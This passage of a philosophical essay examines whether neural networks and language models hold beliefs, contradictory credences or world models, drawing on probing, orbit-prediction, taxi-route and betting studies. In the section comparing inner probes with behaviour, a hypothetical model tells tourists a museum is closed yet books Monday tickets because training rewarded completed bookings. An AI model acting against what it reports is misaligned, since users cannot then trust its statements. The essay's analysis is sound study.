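where the $x_i$ are the inputs, the $h_j$ are the hidden activations, $y$ is the output, and $f$ squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. An output near 1 means "true" and an output near 0 means "false". If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network contains 68 weights and 5 biases.

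Ramsey and colleagues trained the network with back-propagation, a procedure that compares each output with the right answer and adjusts every weight and bias slightly to reduce the error. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also answered correctly that cats have legs and don't have scales, although neither proposition had been in its training.

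They then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". A database would store the seventeenth proposition as one extra entry. But the two networks differed in many places, and no separate part of Network B encoded the new proposition. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that each network stored its information as a whole, with each weight contributing to many propositions.

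The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because two networks trained on the *same* propositions usually differ widely too if they start from different random weights. The coding of the propositions is better evidence. "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each switch on eight inputs, six of which are the same. Each answer therefore uses 32 of the weights that lead to the hidden units, and the two answers share 24 of them. Weights from inputs at zero contribute nothing, so not every weight takes part in every answer, but all four weights that lead to the output unit and all five biases do.

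The coding also contains an exception that counts against the argument. The first two digits for a feature are both 0 in all 16 original propositions, and both 1 in "eggs". In Network B, the eight weights from those two inputs therefore affect the output only when the proposition is about eggs. An engineer could adjust them until "Fish have eggs" produced the same hidden activations as "Fish have legs", which the network classifies as false, without changing the other 16 answers. These weights don't represent the proposition that fish have eggs, since changing them would also affect the answer to "Dogs have eggs". But they allow someone to remove one of the 17 propositions and keep the rest. If the seventeenth had been "Fish have fur", marked false, no weights would have been reserved for it, and the original argument would have been stronger.

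### Which belief was at work

Ramsey and colleagues thought that networks like theirs conflict with the common assumption that there is a fact about which beliefs a person used to reach a conclusion. In their example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying, but we assume that he may have used only one. Ramsey and colleagues argued that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition produced an answer in a network that stores everything together.

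The idea that someone acted on p and not on not-p also assumes that the two beliefs are stored separately. The ticket desk used the website's entry in the hotel's computer and ignored the brochure's. A network of this kind has no separate entry for p that it could use for one answer and ignore for another. We can still say that its answers fit p in one setting and not-p in another, but this describes its behaviour without attributing it to one of two stored beliefs.

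Training such a network on contradictory data doesn't produce two competing entries either. Suppose the trainer marks "Dogs have fur" as true in a fraction $r$ of its appearances and false in the rest. The average squared error for an output $y$ is

$$r(1-y)^2 + (1-r)y^2,$$

which is smallest when $y = r$. If the trainer marks it true half the time, training pushes the output toward 0.5. The network might also give 0.5 for a sentence it had never seen, so the output doesn't separate "both" from "neither", as Belnap's values do. To get a clear contradiction, the trainer could add an input for the word "not". The network could then give more than 0.9 both to "Dogs have fur" and to "Dogs do not have fur", because these would be different inputs and nothing in its design forces the two outputs to add up to 1.

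Ramsey and colleagues concluded, more radically, that if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. They didn't claim that human memory does work this way. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Frances Egan doubts even this conditional claim. She points out that quantum physics doesn't include tables and chairs in its basic description of the world, but that this doesn't imply there are none. Her comparison is persuasive if belief is mainly a matter of what people do, but much less so if beliefs have to be separate causes of people's actions.

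### Patterns that come and go

The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with each input. When Network A received "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Some critics proposed that this pattern is the belief that dogs have fur, since each proposition has its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last even when we aren't thinking about them. For example, you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you rarely think about it. An activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the input that produces it, and the network can have only one pattern at a time.

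Other critics proposed that the lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern, much as sugar is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that the disposition lasts, but denied that it can be active on one occasion and idle on another, as Clouseau's belief about the train can be. They saw no way to separate one disposition from the others, because the same weights produce all the patterns.

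Their reply is strong for a network with a single hidden layer, which goes straight from question to answer. Language models have many layers, and one layer may compute something that a later layer uses. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations in the temporary activations that these layers produce, not in the weights. One of their examples is a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate programs that predict what a model's activations encode. The probes could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

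A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can alter the activations and see whether the output changes. If reversing the pattern for "the hotel is closed" changed a model's verdict on the butler, and reversing the pattern for "the train is out of service" did not, we would have good reason to think the model had relied on the belief about the hotel. A model might also have relied on both beliefs, or used one as a backup, so an experimenter would need to alter them separately and together. Still, it is sensible to ask which belief a model relied on for a particular answer, although Ramsey and colleagues thought nobody could ask that kind of question.

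Probing works less well for a belief the model isn't currently using. If a model relies on p in one conversation and not-p in another, the pattern for each may be present only in its own conversation. Between conversations there are only the weights, which can produce either pattern and also produce everything else the model does. The design of the probe matters too. A probe that classifies each square as black, white or blank can't show that a model represents a square as both black and white, even if it does. To find such a contradiction, researchers would need separate probes for "black" and "white", much as Belnap's computer keeps separate records of affirmation and denial.

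Accounts of belief therefore differ on what it would mean for a trained network to believe both p and not-p. Representationalists would do better to look for the two states in the Othello model's activations than in Network A's weights. Dispositionalists need two patterns of behaviour. Network A does almost nothing besides produce a number, so it would hardly count as believing either p or not-p, even if it answered yes to both. A language model that gives advice, writes plans and uses software could show much more of each pattern, and Schwitzgebel would then probably call it an in-between case. Interpretationists can ascribe both beliefs as long as doing so best predicts what the model does, whether or not anyone can find them inside it.

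### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Researchers who find a pattern that seems to mark sentences as true have to decide whether it deserves to be called a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The state should mostly be right about things the model can be expected to know.
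- **Coherence.** It should be roughly consistent, keep its value when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "p and q".
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it should work for cities, numbers, plants and other subjects.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it to produce its output.

An economist can find out what people believe by offering them bets. A language model has no use for the money, so researchers look inside the model instead, where they can read and change every number.

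No condition is enough by itself. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with over 80 per cent accuracy, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but none with "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences in earlier work, accuracy on common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a representation of "most Westerners believe this" could pass many of the same tests.

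In one thought experiment, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood, and it recommends the newspaper instead. If this happened reliably, it would be evidence that the model used that internal state in giving advice, and not only in answering questions about umbrellas.

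The condition of coherence makes contradictory beliefs hard to identify. Suppose a probe marks both "the museum is open" and "the museum is not open" as true. The model may have inconsistent beliefs, or the probe may be detecting something other than belief, as Azaria and Mitchell's seems to have done. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require perfect coherence, since people don't have it either, so a few contradictions in a largely consistent set need not count against belief. But a researcher who discards every probe that finds contradictions will never find a model with contradictory beliefs. The condition of use helps more. If altering the model's internal state for the first sentence changes how it plans a visit, and altering the state for the second changes what it tells a tourist, then both states function partly as beliefs, and the contradiction is harder to blame on the probe.

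### Whether a language model ought to be consistent

People with inconsistent beliefs have usually made a mistake, although an author who believes each claim in a long book but also believes that the book contains an error may be an exception. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) ask whether a language model with inconsistent states has also made a mistake. A toaster isn't irrational, because no standard of rationality applies to it. They argue that such standards apply to some language models but not others.

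1. A belief is defective if it is false. Other states that represent the world may not be. There is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't.
2. Developers first train a language model to predict how text continues. The job of its internal states is to help with that, and a false state that improves the predictions does its job.
3. So a model with only this training has no beliefs, even if it represents the world.
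4. The text it learns from contradicts itself, so there is no reason to require its internal states to be consistent. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions.
5. Developers often train the model further and reward it for being truthful. Its states can then acquire the job of being true, and since contradictory states can't all be true, the requirement of consistency applies.

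They also define a credence for language models. Someone asks the model whether p is the case. If $as(p)$ is the probability that it replies with some form of "yes", and $ds(p)$ the probability that it replies with some form of "no", then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}.$$

For example, a model that answers "yes" to whether p is true with probability 0.64, answers "no" with probability 0.16, and otherwise avoids the question has a credence of 0.8 in p. If its credence in not-p, calculated the same way, is 0.6, the two credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.4 instead of 1.

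If a model's states aim at truth, it is a fault for its credences in a claim and its negation to add up to more than 1. A theorem by the philosopher James Joyce shows why. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between credences and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Credences of 0.8 in p and 0.6 in not-p score $0.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.40$ if p is true and $0.8^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.80$ if p is false. The coherent credences 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.32 and 0.72. They are more accurate in both cases, which is a reason to prefer them even before anyone knows whether p is true.

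The weakest part of the argument is the fifth step. Human raters can reward only what they *think* is true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, and they also reward answers for being helpful or concise. Even after developers reward a model for truthfulness, much of its behaviour still comes from contradictory text. If the model is inconsistent, it may be failing to meet the standard of truth or succeeding at modelling the text, and Hofweber and colleagues admit it is hard to tell which.

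The argument also makes belief depend on what a state is for. A model might contain the same two conflicting states, and use them in the same ways, before and after this further training, but on their view the states could be beliefs only in the later model. That difference may matter for deciding whether to criticise the model, but it doesn't change how the states guide what the model does. Their definition of credence also covers only how a model responds to questions. If a model answered that the museum was closed on Monday and then booked Monday tickets, its credence that the museum was open would be low by that definition, however many tickets it booked.

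### Looking inside or watching what it does

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside. He challenges them to build a "thought logging" system, which would record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. A complete log would settle many questions about contradictory beliefs. It might show that a model believed at noon that the museum was open, and a minute later, on a different task, that it was closed. But the system's designers would have to decide whether to log idle beliefs as well as those active at the time, and Ramsey and colleagues' argument makes entries for idle beliefs hard to justify from the weights.

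Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside a network is the right place to start. They mainly object that probes are too coarse. A state that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions might be a belief, or it might be an acceptance, which also guides output, appears across many subjects and is fairly coherent. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the situation, because what people accept varies with what is at stake, while what they believe should change only with the evidence. Friedman and Duede also don't see how probes would reveal fragmented beliefs, since a different belief might be active in each context.

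Friedman and Duede support this with an example from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields, and researchers had studied their nervous systems by applying signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, the researchers realised that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism that the broad signals had not revealed. Friedman and Duede want researchers to study language models in a similar way, by varying the wording of requests, the earlier conversation, the training and the available tools, and recording what the models do.

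Schwitzgebel's account of belief* in machines also favours behaviour, because it requires only the right dispositions, however the system stores information. Goldstein and Levinstein take a position between the two. They see strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs and desires. Herrmann and Levinstein preferred internal evidence partly because language models' behaviour was so limited in 2024. That reason is now weaker, since Friedman and Duede can point to models that write and run code and send emails.

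As Friedman and Duede point out, a probe trained on one kind of question could easily miss a belief that guides only another kind of task. But researchers can use the same probe in many situations, and behaviour alone can leave the reasons for a model's actions unclear. Suppose a model tells tourists that the museum is closed on Mondays but books Monday tickets whenever it can use the booking software. Researchers could vary the wording, the stakes and the tools to establish when it does each, which would be enough to fill in a table like Elga and Rayo's. They still wouldn't know whether the model represents the museum as open while it is booking. It might represent the museum as closed throughout and book the tickets anyway, because its training rewarded it for completing bookings. If researchers found a reliable pattern for "the museum is closed", they could check whether it was still present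 during a booking, and whether strengthening it stopped the model from booking.

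## A network trained on planetary orbits

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, a force that also acts on tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict planets' positions would also learn the force behind their motion. They reported that it didn't, and that it behaved as if it had a different law of gravity for each sample of data. The network seems to have several incompatible theories, without a physicist's knowledge of where each one applies.

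They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and left out the planets' pull on one another. They turned each system into a sequence of positions, spaced either one week or six months apart. They then trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. On systems not in its training data, it scored above 0.9999 on $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet hadn't moved.

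### From forces to a formula

Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The network produced positions, not forces. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on a smaller set of data. They gave it the true forces in 9,000 simulated systems and had it estimate the forces in 1,000 others, for which it had received the true force at only two moments each.

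They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers:

1. For each of 1,000 moments, they recorded the two masses, the distance and the network's estimate of the force.
2. A program assembled formulas from these three quantities, constants and six operations: addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, the exponential function and dividing 1 by a number.
3. The program scored each formula by how far its values were from the network's estimates.
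4. It varied the better formulas and scored the results, for 100 rounds.
5. Vafa and colleagues ran the search from three random starting points and took the formula with the best score.

Newton's law takes about ten symbols, well under the limit of 20, so the program could easily have found it. Vafa and colleagues did all this five times, each time with a new random sample of 1,000 moments, which they called a galaxy.

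| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $\dfrac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\dfrac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\dfrac{1}{\frac{1}{r}+m_2}$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\left(\dfrac{0.48}{m_1}\right)\right)$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin\left(r+8569.2+\dfrac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

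For comparison, they used a simple program with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, which estimated each force from the two most similar cases in its data. The same search recovered Newton's law from the program's estimates all five times. They also trained a second network, on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and got yet another formula, $m_1/e^r$.

### Five formulas from one set of outputs

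The five formulas disagree, but this doesn't show that the network has five theories, because all five samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned network. After training, a network of this kind always gives the same estimate for the same input. If the same moment in a planet's orbit were in two samples, the network's estimate would be the same in both, but the two formulas would give different values, so at least one of them would misdescribe the network.

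The appendix describes only one round of fine-tuning, but the caption to the paper's table of formulas suggests that the network was fine-tuned separately for each galaxy. That would have produced five networks with one formula each, which isn't a case of incompatible theories in one network either.

The formulas also look more like failed fits than like laws. Three of them leave out distance and can only take values between 0.54 and 1, whatever the masses, so the largest force they can give is less than twice the smallest. By Newton's law, moving a planet ten times farther away makes the force a hundred times weaker. The formula for Galaxy 4 is negative at about half of all distances, but the size of a force can't be negative. When outputs follow no simple law, a search for short formulas can easily return a different poor fit for each sample. One could test this by adding random errors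 as large as the network's to Newton's forces and running the search on the result.

Lewis used different versions of his map of Princeton depending on where he was. The network's choice of law could not have depended on a planet's galaxy in this way, because nothing in its input identified the galaxy. The interval between positions would be a better candidate, because a marker at the start of each sequence gave it. The Earth moves about a fiftieth of the way round its orbit in a week and halfway round in six months, so different methods of prediction might suit the two intervals. The case for two theories would be much stronger if, in every random sample, the network's forces followed one formula in weekly sequences and a conflicting one in six-monthly sequences.

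### What the further training shows

One could object that fine-tuning creates the laws it is supposed to reveal. The network had never produced a force before, and it was trained for another 10,000 rounds, each with 64 sequences, before anyone looked for a formula. A good tennis player can tell where a ball will land. If a coach used a few examples to teach her to estimate the forces on the ball, and her estimates were wildly wrong, we wouldn't conclude that she had believed a strange theory of force all along.

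This objection refutes the claim that the network already contained the five laws, but Vafa and colleagues were testing which patterns the network favours when it learns from few examples. They start from a theorem that no learning method beats all others on average over every possible pattern, so a learner that does well with few examples must favour some patterns. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should favour patterns that depend on masses, relative positions and velocities. To check whether this one did, they fine-tuned it separately on 100 small data sets, in which each answer was a simple function of those quantities. It often gave similar answers for planets in very different states, and different answers for planets in similar states. This is good evidence that learning to predict orbits hadn't prepared the network to learn about forces.

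Another small test, without any fine-tuning, used three language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with numbers beside ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The numbers were forces, though the prompt didn't mention that. For a single planet, the force multiplied by the square of the distance is constant, so one known value is enough to calculate all the others. Most of the results were poor. These models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so their failure shows only that they didn't apply it to unlabelled numbers. That explanation doesn't fit the orbit network, which was never trained on text and so could not have stated the law.

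### Ellipses or forces

One can predict a planet's next position without a theory of force by fitting an ellipse to enough past positions and continuing it, as Kepler did. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that transformers can learn either this method or one based on force, depending on how much of the past they can use.

Liu and colleagues first examined the original network and blamed its way of encoding positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own list of initially random numbers, so neighbouring intervals began with nothing in common. After training, a probe could recover the coordinates from these lists only roughly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map of space can't calculate distances, and so can't calculate gravity. Their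 argument isn't conclusive, because the lists are only the network's first step. The network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have kept precise information about them in some form.

Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates. Small errors in one prediction made the next one worse, and the simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random errors to the past positions during training largely solved this. Finally, they varied how many past positions a network could use. Two are enough in principle, because over a short time $\Delta t$,

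$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} - GM\,(\Delta t)^2\,\frac{\vec r_i}{|\vec r_i|^3}.$$

Here $\vec r_i$ is the planet's current position relative to the sun, and $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one adds the pull of gravity. Liu and colleagues probed the networks' activations for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse, without fine-tuning the networks on forces.

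| Past positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

So a changed training set-up can produce a network that represents gravitational force almost exactly, but this network didn't recover all of Newton's law. Every simulated sun had the same mass, so the network couldn't learn how the force depends on mass. It also didn't output an equation, and Liu and colleagues found the force only because they knew what to look for. They didn't alter the activations to check that the network used them. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues had recovered Newton's law of gravitation itself from an earlier network, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into its design.

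The networks that could use 100 positions predicted better than those that could use two, because small errors matter less when a network can use a long stretch of orbit. Training for accurate prediction therefore does little to make a network with a long memory represent force. The original network's sequences were 1,000 observations long, so it probably also continued curves, though Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in their own networks and not in that one.

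The original network most likely predicts positions without representing force and has no theory of gravity. An interpretationist might still ascribe to it the tacit belief that planets move in ellipses, because that belief predicts its outputs well, but this would give the network one theory at most. Even if a network represented both ellipses and forces, its theories would be compatible, because Newton's law implies that a single planet circling a much heavier star follows an ellipse.

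### A map with impossible streets

Several of the same researchers had earlier looked for inconsistency in a network that gives directions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or southwest. One network was trained on the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points, and another on random walks through the same streets. Both almost always produced a legal next turn, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

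Vafa and colleagues drew the map that a network's directions implied by keeping the real intersections and adding a street wherever a route required one. The random-walk network's map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers to cross the streets below. Occasional slips don't seem to explain these errors, because when the researchers put random errors into correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

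They also compared different routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A network should allow the same continuations in both cases, because the streets ahead are the same. The shortest-route network did so only 10 per cent of the time, and the random-walk network 50 per cent. The streets the networks treated as open depended on how the taxi had reached the intersection, much as the direction Lewis took to be north depended on where he was.

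Then they forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest-route network | Random-walk network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 51% |

A 1 per cent chance sounds small, but the shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. The chance of at least one detour on a route of that length is

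$$1 - 0.99^{38} \approx 0.32,$$

and the network's success rate fell by 33 percentage points. Almost any detour seems to have been enough to ruin a route.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the networks' activations and found that the one with the impossible streets had an accurate map. They could reliably identify the taxi's position from the random-walk network's activations at 99.6 per cent of intersections. The network also used this information, because when they changed the recorded position to an intersection next to the destination, it usually chose the turn that was correct from there. Its illegal turns came mostly from losing track of the taxi's position, especially late in long rides that were still far from their destination. The patterns for different intersections overlap, so when the signal for the right one is weak, the signal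 for a wrong one can be stronger. Strengthening the right signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. The 2024 test with random errors had ruled out mistakes scattered evenly over all rides, but not mistakes concentrated late in long ones.

Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections from the shortest-route network's activations. They could work out where a street led in only 23.5 per cent of cases, compared with 89.2 per cent for the random-walk network. The shortest-route network did represent the direction of the destination fairly well.

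The detours are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that an inconsistent map does harm. Such a map should do little harm on familiar routes, where a driver needs only one part of it at a time, and cause trouble when a detour leads from one part to another. The shortest-route network failed in this way, but a driver who had memorised routes and had no map of the streets between them would fail in the same way. The random-walk network, whose directions implied impossible streets, coped with most detours because its internal map was largely correct.

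This is also a reason not to infer the orbit network's theory from its outputs, since a strange formula may come from a good representation that the network fails to use. Researchers could test for this by looking for a representation of a planet's distance from the sun in the network's activations, changing that distance, and checking whether the next predicted position shifts as a stronger or weaker gravitational pull would require.

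## Language models asked about one fact in many ways

The orbit network produced only positions, so researchers had to train it further before they could compare its outputs with a law of force. A language model needs no extra training to state a probability, accept a bet and recommend an action on the same matter. Suppose a doctor describes a patient to a model and asks how likely the patient is to have chronic kidney disease, and the model answers 15 per cent. If that is its credence, and its goal is to win points, it should accept a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not, because it would gain 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 points on average. It should decline if the prize is only 4 points, because it would lose 0.25 points on average.

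If the model had several incompatible credences, its answers would differ with the wording of the question. It might output 15 per cent when the doctor asked for a number, but turn down every bet as if the chance were below 5 per cent. In Elga and Rayo's terms, each wording would be an elicitation condition, and the model's access table would need a row for each, instead of the single row that is enough for a model with one credence.

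One odd answer proves little, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Researchers need many answers about many cases, and a way to test whether a single number for each case can account for the answers.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tried this with nine models in three settings, with 500 cases in each. In the medical setting, a model read a person's health record from an American national survey and judged whether that person had chronic kidney disease. Another setting used transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who is a werewolf. The model saw what one innocent player could see and judged whether a particular other player was a werewolf. In the scientific setting, the model read about the two conditions of a social science experiment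 and judged whether the first would produce the higher average result.

For every case, Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the claim was, once as a number, once as a choice among five ranges and once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision under a stated rule, and described four rules in three ways each:

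| Screen if the chance of disease is at least | Bet: points won if the patient is ill, against 1 lost if not | Cost of missing a sick patient, compared with screening a healthy one |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 times |
| 20% | 4 | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 | 9 times |
| 5% | 19 | 19 times |

An agent that simply maximises its average score would make the same choice all the way across a row.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model has a single hidden degree of belief $z$ about each case, and that all 16 answers depend on it. The probability the model reports should vary around $z$, and its chance of acting should rise with $z$. To cover all twelve decisions at once, they used the formula

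$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta\left(\ln\frac{z}{1-z} - \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right),$$

where $P$ is the chance that the model acts and $\tau$ is the threshold that the prompt implies. The slope $\beta$ measures how sharply the model's choices respond to its degree of belief. The offset $\alpha$ measures any general leaning toward acting or against it.

With $z = 0.6$, a threshold of one third and no offset, the belief's odds are 3 to 2 and the threshold's are 1 to 2, so the belief's odds are three times as high. The formula then gives odds of $3^\beta$ to 1 that the model acts. With a slope of $\beta = 4$, that is 81 to 1, or a 99 per cent chance. With a slope of 0.5, it is about 1.7 to 1, or 63 per cent.

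| Degree of belief | Chance of acting with a slope of 4 | Chance of acting with a slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 41% |
| 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 99% | 63% |

Both models lean the right way, but only the one with the steep slope comes close to following the rule.

Smolin and Wilder fitted their equations to most of the cases and tested them on the rest. They estimated $z$ from a model's three probability answers about a new case, then used $z$ to predict the 13 decisions. They also used the decisions to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The fit generally improved with capability across the nine models, which ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The most capable models scored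 between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their outputs. Less capable models scored much lower.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula above to decisions described in two of the three ways, in two of the three settings, and then used it to predict decisions described in the third way in the third setting. The predictions were still accurate for the most capable models.

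They also let each case have two hidden numbers instead of one. If a model had relied on one belief for its reports and an unrelated one for its bets, the second number should have improved the predictions. It made almost no difference for any of the nine models. This is good evidence against two separate beliefs of that kind, at least in these settings.

### Predictable answers that still disagree

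A model can have high concordance even if its answers conflict with each other, because the main test gave every decision prompt its own slope and offset. For example, a model might accept a 2-to-1 bet only when it reports a probability of 80 per cent or more. Its bets would be perfectly predictable from its reports. But it would decline the bet after reporting 60 per cent for a patient, when anyone who really had a credence of 0.6 and wanted points should accept.

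Smolin and Wilder therefore checked the thresholds separately. For each wording, they found the value of $z$ at which a model was as likely to act as not, and compared it with the threshold in the instructions. Weaker models followed the instructions poorly, and the threshold they used depended on the wording. These models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent rule. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could justify this. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

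Asking those models for a probability is also a fairly good way to predict what they will do. When Smolin and Wilder used only the reported probability, the improvement over chance was more than 90 per cent of what they got from using all the other answers together. The reported probability was a much poorer guide for weak models.

However, the study covers only cases in which the model makes a single decision about a single claim with two possible outcomes. Lewis would have passed such a test while he was on Nassau Street, because he would have answered consistently if asked about the street's direction in 16 different ways. Someone would have had to ask him about the street, the railroad and the angle between them, in more than one place, to expose his mistake.

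Each prompt also repeated all the evidence about the case, which leaves little room for fragmentation. Jack, too, could have said who lived in apartment 23-H if someone had handed him the building's directory each time. A model might be consistent about a patient whose record is in the prompt but inconsistent about a fact it learned in training. Single decisions also don't show whether a model would keep relying on the same belief through a task with hundreds of steps. Smolin and Wilder name longer tasks as the next thing to study.

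### Bets against a model's own forecasts

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found far less agreement between models' forecasts and their bets. They tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and small models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They asked each model to forecast the outcomes of questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the model's training data ended. Then they showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet on the side its forecast favoured in more than 79 per cent of cases, and the two GPT models often bet against their forecasts more than half the time.

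In a warm-up, Pal and colleagues offered the models bets on a fair coin at prices that implied a 25 or 75 per cent chance of heads. Every model except Gemma picked the right side each time, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also staked exactly the right amount.

But the coin warm-up may have missed a common mistake, which is to bet on the more likely outcome whatever the price, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. Suppose a model thinks an event is 70 per cent likely and the market puts it at 90 per cent. A ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens then costs 90 cents but is worth only 70 to the model, so the model should bet against the event. A model making this mistake would buy the ticket anyway. Pal and colleagues would count this as acting against its belief, though its credence may be 0.7 throughout. They also found that each model's bets mostly went the same way,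 with a correlation of around 90 per cent, when they changed the goal from winning as much money as possible to a more cautious one. A stable misunderstanding of betting would produce that pattern, but so would a second belief that guides bets and not forecasts.

In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. A consistent model should search more often when its confidence is low. Most did, but the tendency was only moderate. Searching was almost unrelated to Mistral's stated confidence and to Llama's confidence as measured from the probabilities of its output words. Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong, to see whether they would defend the ones they were confident of. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were best at this, and the Gemini models were no better than the small models.

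A model is well calibrated if, for example, its 70 per cent forecasts come true about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration hardly predicted whether models acted consistently with their forecasts, with an average correlation of 0.17.

Other studies disagree about whether models act in line with the confidence they report. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts, compared their decisions with the chances of success they reported, and found the decisions approximately rational. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models could decline to answer, and wrong answers carried a penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90 per cent. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering when penalties were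 so high that they should have declined.

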